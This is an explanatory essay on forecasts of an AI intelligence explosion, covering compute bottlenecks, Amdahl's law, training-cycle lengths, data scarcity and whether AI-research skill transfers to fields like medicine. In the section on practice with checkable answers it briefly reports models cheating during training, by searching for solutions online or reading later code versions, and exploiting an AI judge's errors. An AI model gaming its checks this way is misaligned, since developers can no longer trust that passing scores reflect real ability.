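AI could also turn to research that needs few chips, including mathematical work on algorithms that needs no experiments. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, an AI agent from Google DeepMind that found improvements that cut a language model's training time by 1%. Researchers can check some of these changes by timing the new code, without training a large model. Doubling the speed of training would take about 70 gains of this size, and nobody knows how many remain to be found.

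### Better algorithms and growing research budgets

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, adds that this figure covers reinforcement learning as well as the first phase of training. A reply there points out that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more. Kaplan still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

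The two remarks are compatible if chips helped Anthropic mainly by letting it test better methods, rather than run ever larger final training runs. Kaplan's account makes it hard to argue that capabilities can rise quickly only when training runs grow quickly. It also counts against Whitfill and Wu's fixed ratio, since a company whose research budget grows faster than its training runs can run more full-scale experiments each year. But it doesn't show that Anthropic would have found the same algorithms with a fixed supply of chips.

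METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company's research had sped up over the past year and, by Tadepalli's account, attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. METR confidently ruled out growth in *training* computing power as the cause, according to the journalists Kelvin Chan and Kaitlyn Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Tadepalli argues that more computing power for *research* contributed, because a company has a strong incentive to give researchers more chips when AI makes them more productive, and that allowing for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. If that is right, part of the recent speed-up would not have happened on fixed hardware.

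Better evidence exists, but much of it is secret. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, and that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic told METR that it made its redactions to remove information that could help other developers go faster. However, Anthropic began to report how it allocates its computing power in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026. A few years of such figures from several companies would let economists replace the assumed ratio of one third with measured ones.

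### If a tenth of the work cannot be sped up

Chips are only one possible obstacle. Some research tasks might stay slow because AI can't do them, or because they consist of waiting. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl made a general argument about such cases. If a share *p* of a job goes *s* times as fast and the rest goes at the old speed, the whole job speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

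If AI does nine-tenths of the work 10 times as fast, the whole job goes 5.3 times as fast. If it does that part 100 times as fast, the whole job goes 9.2 times as fast. However fast AI does its part, the whole job can't go more than 10 times as fast.

Estimates of AI's current contribution already show this effect. *My picture of the present in AI* suggests that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast at a leading company but AI progress as a whole only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The second figure is lower because engineering is only part of the labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms are only part of progress. By Amdahl's formula, these figures imply that engineering accounts for 35% to 44% of the total. Even instantaneous engineering would then make progress only 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast, compared with the factor of 5 that Kokotajlo and Lifland give a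 superhuman coder.

The formula assumes that the slow part of the work stays the same size, but it could shrink. If half of all experiments are useless, an AI that can identify them in advance will spend only half as much time waiting. Kokotajlo and Lifland's factor of 5 depends on changes of this kind, and there is some evidence for them. Chan and colleagues cite studies in which AI systems were sometimes better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed.

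Suppose a tenth of AI research consists of experiments that can't be sped up. The next table shows how long Kokotajlo and Lifland's takeoff, from superhuman coder to superintelligence, would last if AI could reduce the number of experiments it needed. The table uses their central estimates of the work and lets their multiplier rise as before until it reaches the ceiling.

| Reduction in experiments needed | Highest possible speed-up | Length of takeoff (years) |
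|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 11.9 |
| 2-fold | 20 | 6.1 |
| 5-fold | 50 | 2.7 |
| 10-fold | 100 | 1.7 |
| no ceiling | no limit | 0.86 |

These longer times result from assuming a tighter limit than Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast did. They should not be added to the forecast, because its multipliers already allow for scarce chips. If a tenth of the work isn't sped up at all, ten months become twelve years. Most of the extra time comes at the end, where the forecast relied on multipliers in the hundreds and thousands.

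Choosing experiments better recovers a lot of that time, but recovering nearly all of it takes exceptional judgement. In the survey behind the *AI 2027* multipliers, the difference in research taste between a company of median researchers and a company of the best ones made a difference of about a factor of 3. Shortening the takeoff by that factor would leave it at about four years. Shortening it tenfold would need a second improvement in taste of the same size, beyond the best human researchers.

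Good judgement also cannot shrink every kind of slow work. If half of the slow tenth were experiments and the other half were training runs and approvals that the company could not skip, perfect judgement about experiments would raise the ceiling only from 10 to 20. Some experiments would also remain, because an AI can learn to predict results only from evidence, and most of the evidence in a new area of research has yet to be collected.

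Running existing AI more efficiently doesn't speed up research that is held up by a task AI can't do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore models efficiency and capability separately. It defines efficiency as the research AI produces per unit of computing power on tasks it can already do, and capability as the share of research tasks it can do. By Amdahl's formula, once AI does 90% of the work almost instantly, another thousandfold gain in efficiency adds almost nothing, while increasing the share to 99% raises the maximum speedup from 10 times to 100 times.

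### When AI also speeds up chip research

All these ceilings assume a fixed supply of chips. In the formula for research effort, doubling both inputs doubles the result whatever the value of σ. A company with twice the chips could run twice as many experiments and twice as many automated researchers, so research would go twice as fast even if neither could replace the other at all.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy with two feedback loops. Research in one sector makes research in others more productive, as when better chips speed up work on software, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns, even if software research alone does not outweigh them.

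In their simple simulation, based on trends in AI progress, AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors. The model reaches a mathematical singularity within six years, so it would reach any finite level of ability sooner. Six years is still much longer than a forecast of one year, and the result depends on more than software.

Bottlenecks do not overturn the result as long as AI takes over further tasks fast enough. Amdahl's formula gives a rough idea of why. It limits the speedup to one divided by the share of research that AI can't do, so the limit doubles every year if that share halves every year, but stays at 10 if the share stops falling at a tenth. Chan and colleagues caution that there are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would hold back the rest.

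*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), likewise finds that a need for people, computing power or data can break the feedback loop, and that growing revenue might repair it by paying for more chips and data. The paper uses the term "self-sustaining acceleration" only for progress that speeds up without growth in these outside inputs. A company that kept accelerating only because it bought more chips every year would not qualify, even though its progress might look just as fast to everyone else.

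Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the chance that software feedback alone could sustain acceleration at about 50%, compared with about 65% for better chip technology alone and about 80% for making more chips. The feedback loop from making more chips also has the longest delays.

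## How long each cycle of improvement takes

Software improvements take time to feed back into research too. The growth equations behind *r* assume that an improvement speeds up research as soon as someone discovers it. In practice, a company usually has to train a new AI first, and until that AI is ready, the existing ones work at their old level. Ord calls the length of each cycle the generation time, a term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. He shows that growth cannot reach infinity at a finite date unless generation times shrink towards zero, however much each new AI improves on the last.

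### Why bigger gains cannot make up for a fixed cycle

Steps in AI development can last months or years, and a smooth equation can then be badly wrong. Such an equation works well when the steps are very short, as in the squeal of a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the volume jumps about ten times a second.

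Let $A_n$ be the AI's ability after *n* trips round the loop, and let $T_n$ be the length of the *n*th trip. The *n*th improved AI is ready at the date

$$t_n = T_1 + T_2 + \dots + T_n$$

Ord's theorem says that ability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n < \infty \qquad \text{and} \qquad A_n \to \infty$$

The generation times must add up to a finite total, and ability must eventually pass every level. Ord calls the first requirement the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who divided a journey into infinitely many shrinking steps.

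If the cycle times add up to infinity, only a finite number of cycles can finish before any given date. Each cycle adds a finite amount of ability, so ability is still finite on that date. If ability has a ceiling, even infinitely many cycles cannot raise it past that ceiling. But if the cycle times add up to a finite total and ability has no ceiling, infinitely many cycles finish by a finite date, and together they take ability past every level.

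Any minimum length for a cycle therefore rules out singular growth. Suppose an AI's ability *A* increases by *A*² every three months, starting from 2. Over a year, it grows from 2 to 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442, which is enormous but finite. The continuous version of the same rule, $dA/dt = A^2$ with time measured in cycles, reaches infinity after half a cycle, or about six weeks, before the company has finished its first improved AI.

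In this example the doubling time falls from about eight weeks in the first cycle to about eight days in the fourth, although every cycle lasts three months. Ord warns against confusing the two measures for this reason. The doubling time combines the length of a cycle with the size of the gain:

$$D_n = \frac{T_n}{\log_2(A_n/A_{n-1})}$$

Doublings that keep getting shorter, like those in models with *r* above 1, therefore don't imply that cycles are getting shorter.

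In two more of Ord's examples, each condition holds without the other. In one loop, the trips take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and each trip multiplies ability by $2^A$. In the other, the *n*th trip takes $1/n^{1.01}$, which is only slightly less, and adds 1/*n* to ability. Only the second loop has a singularity, because its times add up to about 100.6, while those in the first add up to infinity.

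Suppose both loops start with an ability of 1 and a first trip of one year. The first loop has no singularity, but its ability reaches a number with 620 digits in just over two years. The second takes almost nine years to reach 10, and its singularity is a century away. Knowing which loop has a singularity therefore doesn't help to identify which one to worry about.

### The early series with a shortest cycle

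The old argument from computer speeds meets both conditions. Its doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, 3 months and so on, for a total of 4 years. If no doubling can take less than three months, the first four still take 3.75 years, but each later one takes three months, so growth settles at four doublings, or 16-fold, a year. A millionfold gain is about 20 doublings, so the remaining 16 take four more years, and the whole gain takes 7.75 years instead of just under 4.

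| Shortest possible doubling | Final growth per year | Years to a thousandfold gain | Years to a millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| no minimum | no limit | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 month | 4,096-fold | 4.3 | 5.1 |
| 3 months | 16-fold | 5.3 | 7.8 |
| 6 months | 4-fold | 7.0 | 12 |
| 1 year | 2-fold | 11 | 21 |

None of the series with a minimum cycle length has a mathematical singularity, but some could still produce a hard takeoff. Once cycles have shrunk to a one-month minimum, a thousandfold gain takes ten months. If that gain is enough to go from human-level to far superhuman AI, this is a hard takeoff by most definitions. With a three-month minimum, the same gain takes two and a half years, so it would count as a hard takeoff only if a much smaller gain were enough.

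The table also assumes that each cycle brings one doubling. If each three-month cycle brought a tenfold gain, a millionfold gain would take 18 months. The theorem doesn't show which rate is realistic, so a forecaster still has to estimate how long real cycles are and how much AI could improve in each.

### How long real cycles are

The improvement loops Ord describes take anywhere from seconds to decades per cycle. Designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. Improvements to pretraining, the first and most expensive phase of training, take months to yield benefits. The software that gives a model tools and guides it through long tasks is called a scaffold, and an AI can redesign its own in seconds.

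A takeoff cannot rely on the fastest loop, rewriting the scaffold, alone, because a scaffold is only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. An unchanged model that kept rewriting its scaffold would probably find some improvements and then run out. Fine-tuning, the later phase of training, is also much faster than pretraining, and companies can repeat it on the same model. Chan and colleagues list repeated fine-tuning as a way to avoid long training runs, but say it is unclear how far it can go.

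The hardware loop may be slowing. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each further tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year to the time between planning the increase and having it.

Pretraining runs have been getting longer too. Epoch AI found that the time developers spend training the largest language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expects the growth to stop around 2027, because runs longer than about nine months are not worth it. A company that wants to release a model on a given date can start earlier and train for longer, but it then has to use older methods and chips. If methods and chips together improve at a continuous rate *g*, a run of length *L* is worth

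$$L\,e^{-gL}$$

which is largest when *L* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI's figures are a threefold gain a year from algorithms and 1.35-fold from hardware, so *g* is about 1.4 and the best length is 8.6 months.

If algorithms improved ten times as fast, *g* would rise to about 11.3 and the best run length would fall to about a month. On the same chips, a one-month run uses an eighth as much computing power as an 8.6-month run, but algorithms improving at the faster pace would make up the difference in about ten weeks. Forecasters can therefore use today's run lengths to estimate how long cycles would be at the start of a takeoff, but those lengths are much less useful for estimating later cycles.

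### Retraining from scratch

Eth and Davidson consider companies that choose to shorten their training runs. If algorithms become 30 times as efficient, a company can finish a run in a third of the time and use the remaining factor of 10 to train a more capable AI. Suppose the first run after full automation takes two months and each later run takes a fixed fraction *k* of the previous run's time. All the runs together then take 2/(1 − *k*) months, which is 20 months if *k* is 0.9 and 8 months if *k* is 0.75.

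This series meets the Zeno condition as long as the runs keep shrinking. With *k* at 0.75, each run would take about a week after seven months. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that efficiency gains used to shorten runs can't also be used to improve the AI, so progress accelerates less. They also acknowledge that it might be impossible to keep shortening the runs while keeping *r* above 1.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much that trade slows acceleration. Without retraining, its central estimate is that software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. Retraining raises this to six, because one more doubling has to go into halving the length of training runs, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. In a very aggressive case, where one doubling would be enough without retraining,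 retraining raises the number to two.

The 20% figure is based on the assumption that companies have been shortening their runs all along. Forethought also built a simple model in which full automation arrives suddenly, with software doubling about once a month (roughly ten times today's pace) while training runs are still long. The table shows how many months that model takes to reach infinity.

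| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run of 30 days | First run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes an intelligence explosion two to three and a half times as long. Forethought concludes that an explosion lasting less than ten months is unlikely unless training runs already take a month or less when it starts, or AI improves a lot without retraining.

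Even these delays may be too short. The model can reach infinity only because it describes a single AI that trains continuously, so every discovery improves the rest of its training. If a company instead trains each new AI from scratch, the generations are separate and Ord's theorem applies.

The next table shows how releasing AI in separate generations affects the time to a thousandfold gain in efficiency. It uses Ho and Whitfill's central *r* for language models, 1.9. It assumes that a new AI appears at fixed intervals, that each one includes everything researchers have learned by then, and that the automated researchers do not improve between releases. The two columns on the right give the time in months, for starting doubling times of 4.5 and 0.45 months.

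| Time between new AIs | Starting at today's pace | Starting ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| none (smooth growth) | 15 | 1.5 |
| 1 month | 19 | 4 |
| 3 months | 24 | 9 |
| 6 months | 30 | 12 |

In the smooth model, a tenfold faster start makes everything ten times as fast, but if a new AI arrives only every three months, the same faster start makes the gain less than three times as fast. The sudden arrival of millions of automated researchers, which mattered more than any plausible change in *r*, loses much of its effect if months pass between generations.

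The table still understates the time needed, because a real training run uses the methods known when it starts, and anything discovered during the run has to wait for the next one. With three-month runs back to back, the thousandfold gain from today's pace takes about three years instead of two. But the table also leaves out improvements that don't require retraining, such as better scaffolds and cheaper ways to run the same model, which would shorten the time.

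Forecasters have only recently begun to count this delay. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) reports that the AI Futures Model now simulates the training run of the leading AI. Earlier versions applied each software improvement without allowing time for a company to train an AI that used it. The change made takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely in the model, so the December 2025 version's shares of fast takeoffs are probably a little too high.

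Halstead took the omission as a sign that the model might lack other sequential steps. He forecast a 25% chance that some such obstacle would make progress from an Automated Coder to a Top-Expert-Dominating AI take at least six months.

The last of the three stages in the *AI 2027* takeoff forecast, from a superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence, takes two months, less than one training run takes now. If that stage needed only one three-month run, the takeoff would be delayed by only a month. If each stage needed three generations of AI, at three months per generation, the takeoff would last at least 27 months instead of ten. The forecast estimates how many years the research would take humans working without AI, but those estimates do not show how many generations of AI it would take.

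### How much research fits into one cycle

If a new AI arrives every three months, efficiency in the slower-starting calculation above rises more than a thousandfold in a single generation, between months 27 and 30. The equation allows this because there are an enormous number of AI researchers by then, and it assumes that all of them can be useful at once.

Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that adding researchers is unlikely to shorten each cycle of improvement without limit. If a robot factory hired any number of today's engineers, its productivity would not double in the next ten minutes, because somebody has to identify, build and test each possible improvement, usually several times over. In AI experiments, some computations also have to wait for earlier ones to finish. More chips let a company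 run more experiments at once, but they don't make a single experiment finish sooner.

In his version of the growth equation, the limit on useful research effort rises with what he calls parallelization technology, which includes better simulators and software that coordinates teams of AI agents. If the limit rises at least as fast as the research workforce, the usual models still hold. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If the limit only grows exponentially, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

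Nobody has measured which case applies to AI. Automated researchers should be much easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with everything the others know. Trammell therefore expects that the limit could rise sharply when AI takes over the research. He suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to see when extra agents start duplicating one another's work. Until someone runs that test, forecasts of a thousandfold gain in one three-month cycle rely on the least tested part of the model.

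### What a period of faster growth can show

Ord thinks it very unlikely that companies could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero, and he sketches a plausible course for an explosion:

- At first, human researchers set the pace and AI improves exponentially.
- AI then takes over more of the research and the cycles get shorter, so the growth rate itself rises.
- When the cycles can get no shorter, growth settles into a new and much faster exponential.
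- Finally, AI approaches some limit on ability and growth slows down.

During the second phase, the data could look very much like the start of a mathematical singularity. Suppose AI ability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. In a power-law model, that rising rate would point to a singularity. But if the pattern continued, ability would follow $e^{0.05t^2}$, with *t* in months, which is finite at every date, though it would still rise more than a thousandfold in the first year.

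No finite amount of data can show whether growth is singular, because that depends on everything that happens afterwards. Slow growth can speed up later, and cycles that have shortened steadily can reach a minimum length next month. Ord still counts returns above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion, especially since measurements of AI ability are noisy and small differences near the threshold lead to very different outcomes. He suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, which would at least show whether cycles are shortening and how far they have to go.

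The choice of measure can also mislead. METR's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI completes 50% of the time. Ord compares it to the average time a machine runs between failures. If the machine stops failing, that average becomes infinite, but its reliability has only risen to 100%. Likewise, an infinite time horizon would mean that AI could do the kinds of task in METR's test perfectly, at any length. It could still lack skills that the test leaves out, such as creativity or learning from a few examples.

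Defenders of fast takeoff can accept all of this. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion without reference to infinity, and their forecast of a tenfold speed-up within about a year and a half doesn't depend on progress becoming infinite. The theorem alone doesn't push that date back, though delays from retraining could. Ord adds that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year and many of the same dangers.

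A minimum cycle length therefore rules out the Singularity only in its mathematical sense, not in Vinge's or Kurzweil's. With a new AI every three months, either of their versions could arrive in one year if it took four more generations, or in five years if it took twenty.

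## Training data and the step from AI research to every other skill

An AI that is far better than any human at AI research could still be worse than a good doctor at medicine. The *AI 2027* takeoff forecast has AI learn all other skills in the last gap, which it estimates would take humans 95 years of research to close. For each kind of work, the AI needs some mix of examples to learn from, a place to practise, and reliable feedback on its attempts. Programming provides all three readily, but most other fields do not.

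### When human text stops keeping pace

Language models get most of their general knowledge by learning to predict text that people have written. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated the usable stock of public text at about 300 trillion tokens, after allowing for quality and for how often a model can usefully reread the same text. If trends continued, models would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. In *AI in 2030* (September 2025), Epoch AI puts the stock between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens and says the largest training runs could exhaust it before 2030. Chan and colleagues, who rely on the 2024 estimate, expect internet data to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028.

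*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) gives a more pessimistic estimate, that the available text covers only about 10% of what the next generation of models would need. But this assumes that the next generation will use a hundred times the computing power, and therefore ten times the text, and that current models already use nearly all the available text.

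Finding more text would not help for long. Training datasets have grown 2.7-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, so a stock ten times as large would last only ln 10 ÷ ln 2.7 ≈ 2.3 years longer. Images, audio and video might enlarge the stock that much, but nobody knows how far they would improve the abilities people pay for. Training on the same text repeatedly helps a little. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites work showing that up to about four passes work almost as well as training on new text, after which the gains fade quickly.

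A shortage of text is less of a threat to a software intelligence explosion than it sounds, because developers need more text mainly to train larger models on more chips, and a software intelligence explosion needs few extra chips. The company would still have all the text its existing models learned from, but it would be short of data on particular skills, especially those people rarely write down. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists medical data, high-quality code and mathematical text among the scarce kinds. Yet AI has improved very quickly at code and mathematics, because developers found a substitute for the missing text.

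### Practice on tasks with checkable answers

The substitute was practice, which doesn't require anyone to write out solutions. A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever led to the right ones. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, explains that it is often hard to demonstrate the right path to an answer but easy to check the answer. Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek's R1 needed only tens of millions of tokens of human-made material for its reasoning training, from which it generated trillions of tokens of attempts.

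This only works if the model sometimes succeeds. Common training methods compare several attempts at one task, so a task the model always fails teaches it nothing. In early 2026 Barber and Denain gathered the views of 18 people at AI companies and at the start-ups that build practice tasks for them. Several wanted a success rate of at least 2% to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

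$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

A model that succeeds at a task 2% of the time has a 73% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. If its success rate is one in 10,000, that chance is only 0.6%. Practice can therefore strengthen an ability the model already has to some degree, but to start on a new one, the model needs examples or a series of easier tasks.

A checker also has to test for the right thing. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that automatic checks are often less noisy than human ratings but usually capture a narrow notion of quality. Code can pass every test and still be badly designed. Models also learn to cheat, for example by searching for the solution online or reading later versions of the code they are supposed to fix. The people Barber and Denain interviewed said that preventing such cheating is their most important quality requirement and takes many rounds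 of revision.

### Whether the skill carries over

The last step, from AI research to every other skill, would be easy if practice on checkable tasks made AI better at everything. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of this on a small language model. They trained copies of the model on 5,000 prompts each, varying only the type of prompt and the source of the score. For conversation, which has no right answers, the score came from a reward model, a separate AI trained on a large collection of human preferences. The table gives the results as percentages.

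| Training | Mathematics | Programming | Open-ended conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, with a checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Questions from many subjects, with a checker | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Conversation, with a reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Training on mathematics made the model much better at programming, although the mathematics prompts contained almost no code. It also improved conversation, but only to about half the level the reward model achieved. More checkable data did not close the gap: another model, trained with a checker on 46 times as many questions from many subjects, scored 30.3 on the same conversation test.

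So reasoning skill transfers, but judging what makes a good answer in an open-ended field seems to require feedback from that field. Models trained on conversation did about as well at mathematics as models trained on mathematics, without being given any correct answers. A good judge can therefore replace a checker if there are enough human judgements to train the judge. However, these results are for small models, and satisfying an AI judge in conversation is very different from practising medicine.

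Some doubt that practice creates new abilities, because a model can only learn from attempts it can already make. Epoch AI raised this possibility in 2025 and called the question unsettled. Yin and colleagues found that their trained models beat the original on competition mathematics even when each model had up to 32 attempts at a problem. This suggests that training did more than make the model produce its best existing answers more often, although the result might differ with more attempts.

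AI companies behave as if training in one area only partly improves skill in others. They buy practice tasks for many areas, including spreadsheets, expense reports and customer databases. The founder of one start-up told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but carry over less well to other work. This is only weak evidence about far more capable AI, because a company will pay for direct practice whenever that is cheaper than waiting for general skill to improve.

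The best-known measures of AI progress cannot settle the question. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that METR's time horizons are based entirely on tasks that a program can score, which leaves out much of the judgement that real work requires. METR also found that Anthropic's AI is improving about twice as fast as a year ago, but Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that this finding is limited to tasks that are easy to measure.

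### Half a jump, or a project for every field

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that the step from AI research to every other cognitive task is about half the size of the earlier jump from a superhuman to a superintelligent AI researcher. They reason that many of the skills of an extremely good AI researcher will transfer, especially if its training environments teach general skills. They expect AI-generated data to fill much of the gap where human data runs short. They also note that superhuman coders could build richer and more varied training environments quickly and cheaply.

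Their own method shows how small this makes the step. Each full jump multiplies the total research done by 2.25, starting from 33.75 years, and this step is the last half of the 1.25 jumps to superintelligence:

$$33.75 \times \left(2.25^{1.25} - 2.25^{0.75}\right) \approx 31 \text{ years}$$

At that stage AI works at least 250 times as fast as the human staff would, so 31 years of work takes at most 45 days. In that time AI would become far better than the best professionals at medicine, law, teaching, diplomacy and everything else people do with their minds.

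The opposing view is that each field requires separate work. Much of what experts know is tacit, meaning that they can use it but have never put it into words. A decision may take years to show its effects, and many records are missing because nobody had a reason to keep them. Epoch AI says specialist data is likely to be crucial where there is no reason to expect transfer from other data and collecting it takes special knowledge, skills or equipment. AlphaFold depended on a database of protein structures that laboratories had determined experimentally over several decades. Chan and colleagues expect AI research to supply its own fast feedback, while fields such as biology may have to rely on slower, noisier or more expensive feedback from the real world.

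Kokotajlo and Lifland report a different objection from Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who think AI research requires so many abilities that AI may automate it only after automating much ordinary work. That would delay the start of the takeoff but shorten the last step, because an AI able to do all AI research would already be good at most other things. Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that the abilities are broad and would transfer. They still expect companies to automate AI research early, because it is valuable to them, relies on cognitive skills and offers easy access to data.

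Money is unlikely to be the obstacle. Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000 to make, according to Barber and Denain. At that price, a thousand tasks for each of a thousand occupations would cost between $200 million and $2 billion. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion in a year on such environments.

Expert time is harder to get. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, a data supplier reported that its experts had worked 2.5 million hours in one quarter, equivalent to about 5,000 full-time workers. Superhuman coders would help with only part of this work. Building a simulated hospital system is mostly engineering, but writing good tasks for it depends more on knowledge of the field. Managing the experts and checking their work now holds suppliers back.

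Developers can also replace the checker with an AI judge that scores answers against a list of criteria. *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards* (Brown, 2026) covers this approach among other methods. The judge's scores are only as good as its criteria and its understanding, and the model in training may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. These problems get worse above the human level, where experts can no longer say with confidence which of two answers is better.

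Even if every field is a separate project, AI could work on all of them at once. The calendar time would then depend on the slowest field. A forecaster who excludes a few slow fields from "virtually every cognitive task" could therefore predict a much earlier date than one who includes them.

### A compiler and a clinic

A compiler translates a program into computer instructions, and compiler engineers try to make those instructions run faster without changing the result. To learn this work, an AI needs a computer and programs to practise on, and huge numbers of programs already exist. It changes the compiler, checks that each program still gives the right output, and measures how long it takes to run. If a trial takes ten minutes, a thousand computers can run 144,000 trials a day. Tests can miss rare errors, but finding them takes only more computing.

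Clinical medicine has plenty of records too, but they mostly show what happened to patients under the treatment their doctors chose. Doctors often give stronger treatments to sicker patients, so a good treatment can look harmful. The records also leave out much of what a doctor noticed and what happened to patients who never came back.

Suppose an AI proposes a treatment that it expects to cut deaths within a year from 10% of patients to 8%. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, the standard formula gives

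$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.08 \times 0.92)}{(0.10 - 0.08)^2} \approx 3{,}200$$

patients in each group. Doctors have to recruit 6,400 people and then wait a year. If an idea takes ten successive rounds of improvement, the compiler engineer needs less than two hours and the doctor more than ten years. A thousand trials at once would test more ideas, but they would not shorten that sequence.

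AI could match good doctors much sooner than this. It can learn from textbooks, case records and expert ratings, and in many cases a scan or biopsy confirms a diagnosis within days. It might also surpass them by making better use of existing evidence. Kokotajlo and Lifland's half jump could be about right if the cognitive task is to choose the best treatment given current knowledge, but six weeks is far too short if the task includes discovering which new treatments work.

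### Learning from less data

The last step would be much smaller if AI learned as much from each example as people do. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 330 million words in thirty years. The stock of public text is several hundred thousand times larger, so an AI that learned as efficiently as people do would have more than enough, though people also learn from their senses and from acting in the world.

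Researchers have made some progress on training models with less data. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* describes a test in which models may use only 100 million tokens of text but practically unlimited computing power. Developers get considerably more out of the text by discouraging models from memorising it and by combining several models into one. But these methods use extra chips to save data, and chips are also scarce in a software intelligence explosion.

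People also keep learning on the job, while an AI model normally learns nothing from its work until the company trains it again. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 post, Kokotajlo named continual learning and data efficiency as the two limitations of current AI that he found especially plausible. He would not be very surprised if AI had come only a small fraction of the way to the human level, but he also thought it might get there within a few years.

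He was not sure that automating AI research requires either ability. A company could pool the experience of all its deployed AIs, update the model regularly, give it very large files of notes, and build new practice environments as needed. Pooling could make up for a lot of inefficiency. If 10,000 copies of a medical AI each saw 20 patients a day, they would see more patients in a day than most doctors see in a career. Kokotajlo expects that once automation has greatly accelerated AI research, breakthroughs in data efficiency and continual learning will soon follow.

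If he is right, AI will already learn efficiently by the time it is applied to medicine and law, so the last step will be small. If the automated researchers do not find methods for learning efficiently, they will have to collect data field by field. Two forecasters who disagree about which will happen could be years apart on when superintelligence arrives, even if they agree on every earlier milestone.

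The trial needs 3,200 patients in each group because chance variation in who dies would mislead even a perfect learner in a smaller trial. AI could reduce that number by predicting which patients will benefit. It could also shorten the wait for results by using early signs such as blood test results, but someone would first have to show that those signs predict survival.

The main forecasting models do not represent data separately. The standard growth equations that Ord sets out contain research labour, computing power and efficiency. The AI Futures Project's model implicitly assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms, which is one reason Lifland's own forecast is later than the model's. The model's makers describe its conversion of AI research ability into general ability as "very rough". In the *AI 2027* takeoff forecast, the half jump has to cover both data and this conversion.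 If a tenth of its 31 years of work were spent waiting for data that AI could not speed up, the step would take more than three years instead of six weeks.

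## Laboratories, factories and the physical economy

If "Singularity" means a transformed material world, more work remains once superintelligence exists. Somebody has to run new experiments, build prototypes and find out why they break. The world needs many more machine tools, chip plants, power stations and robots. Governments have to grant permits, and firms and households have to want the results. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 118 human-only years include none of this work because they cover only the research that leads to better AI.

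### What extra intelligence cannot hurry

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, imagines millions of AIs in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, each smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He asks how much they would help with each task. More intelligence may add little to a science that has run out of data, just as more pilots add little to an air force that has run out of planes. Particle physicists, for example, already have many theories and too little accelerator data to choose between them.

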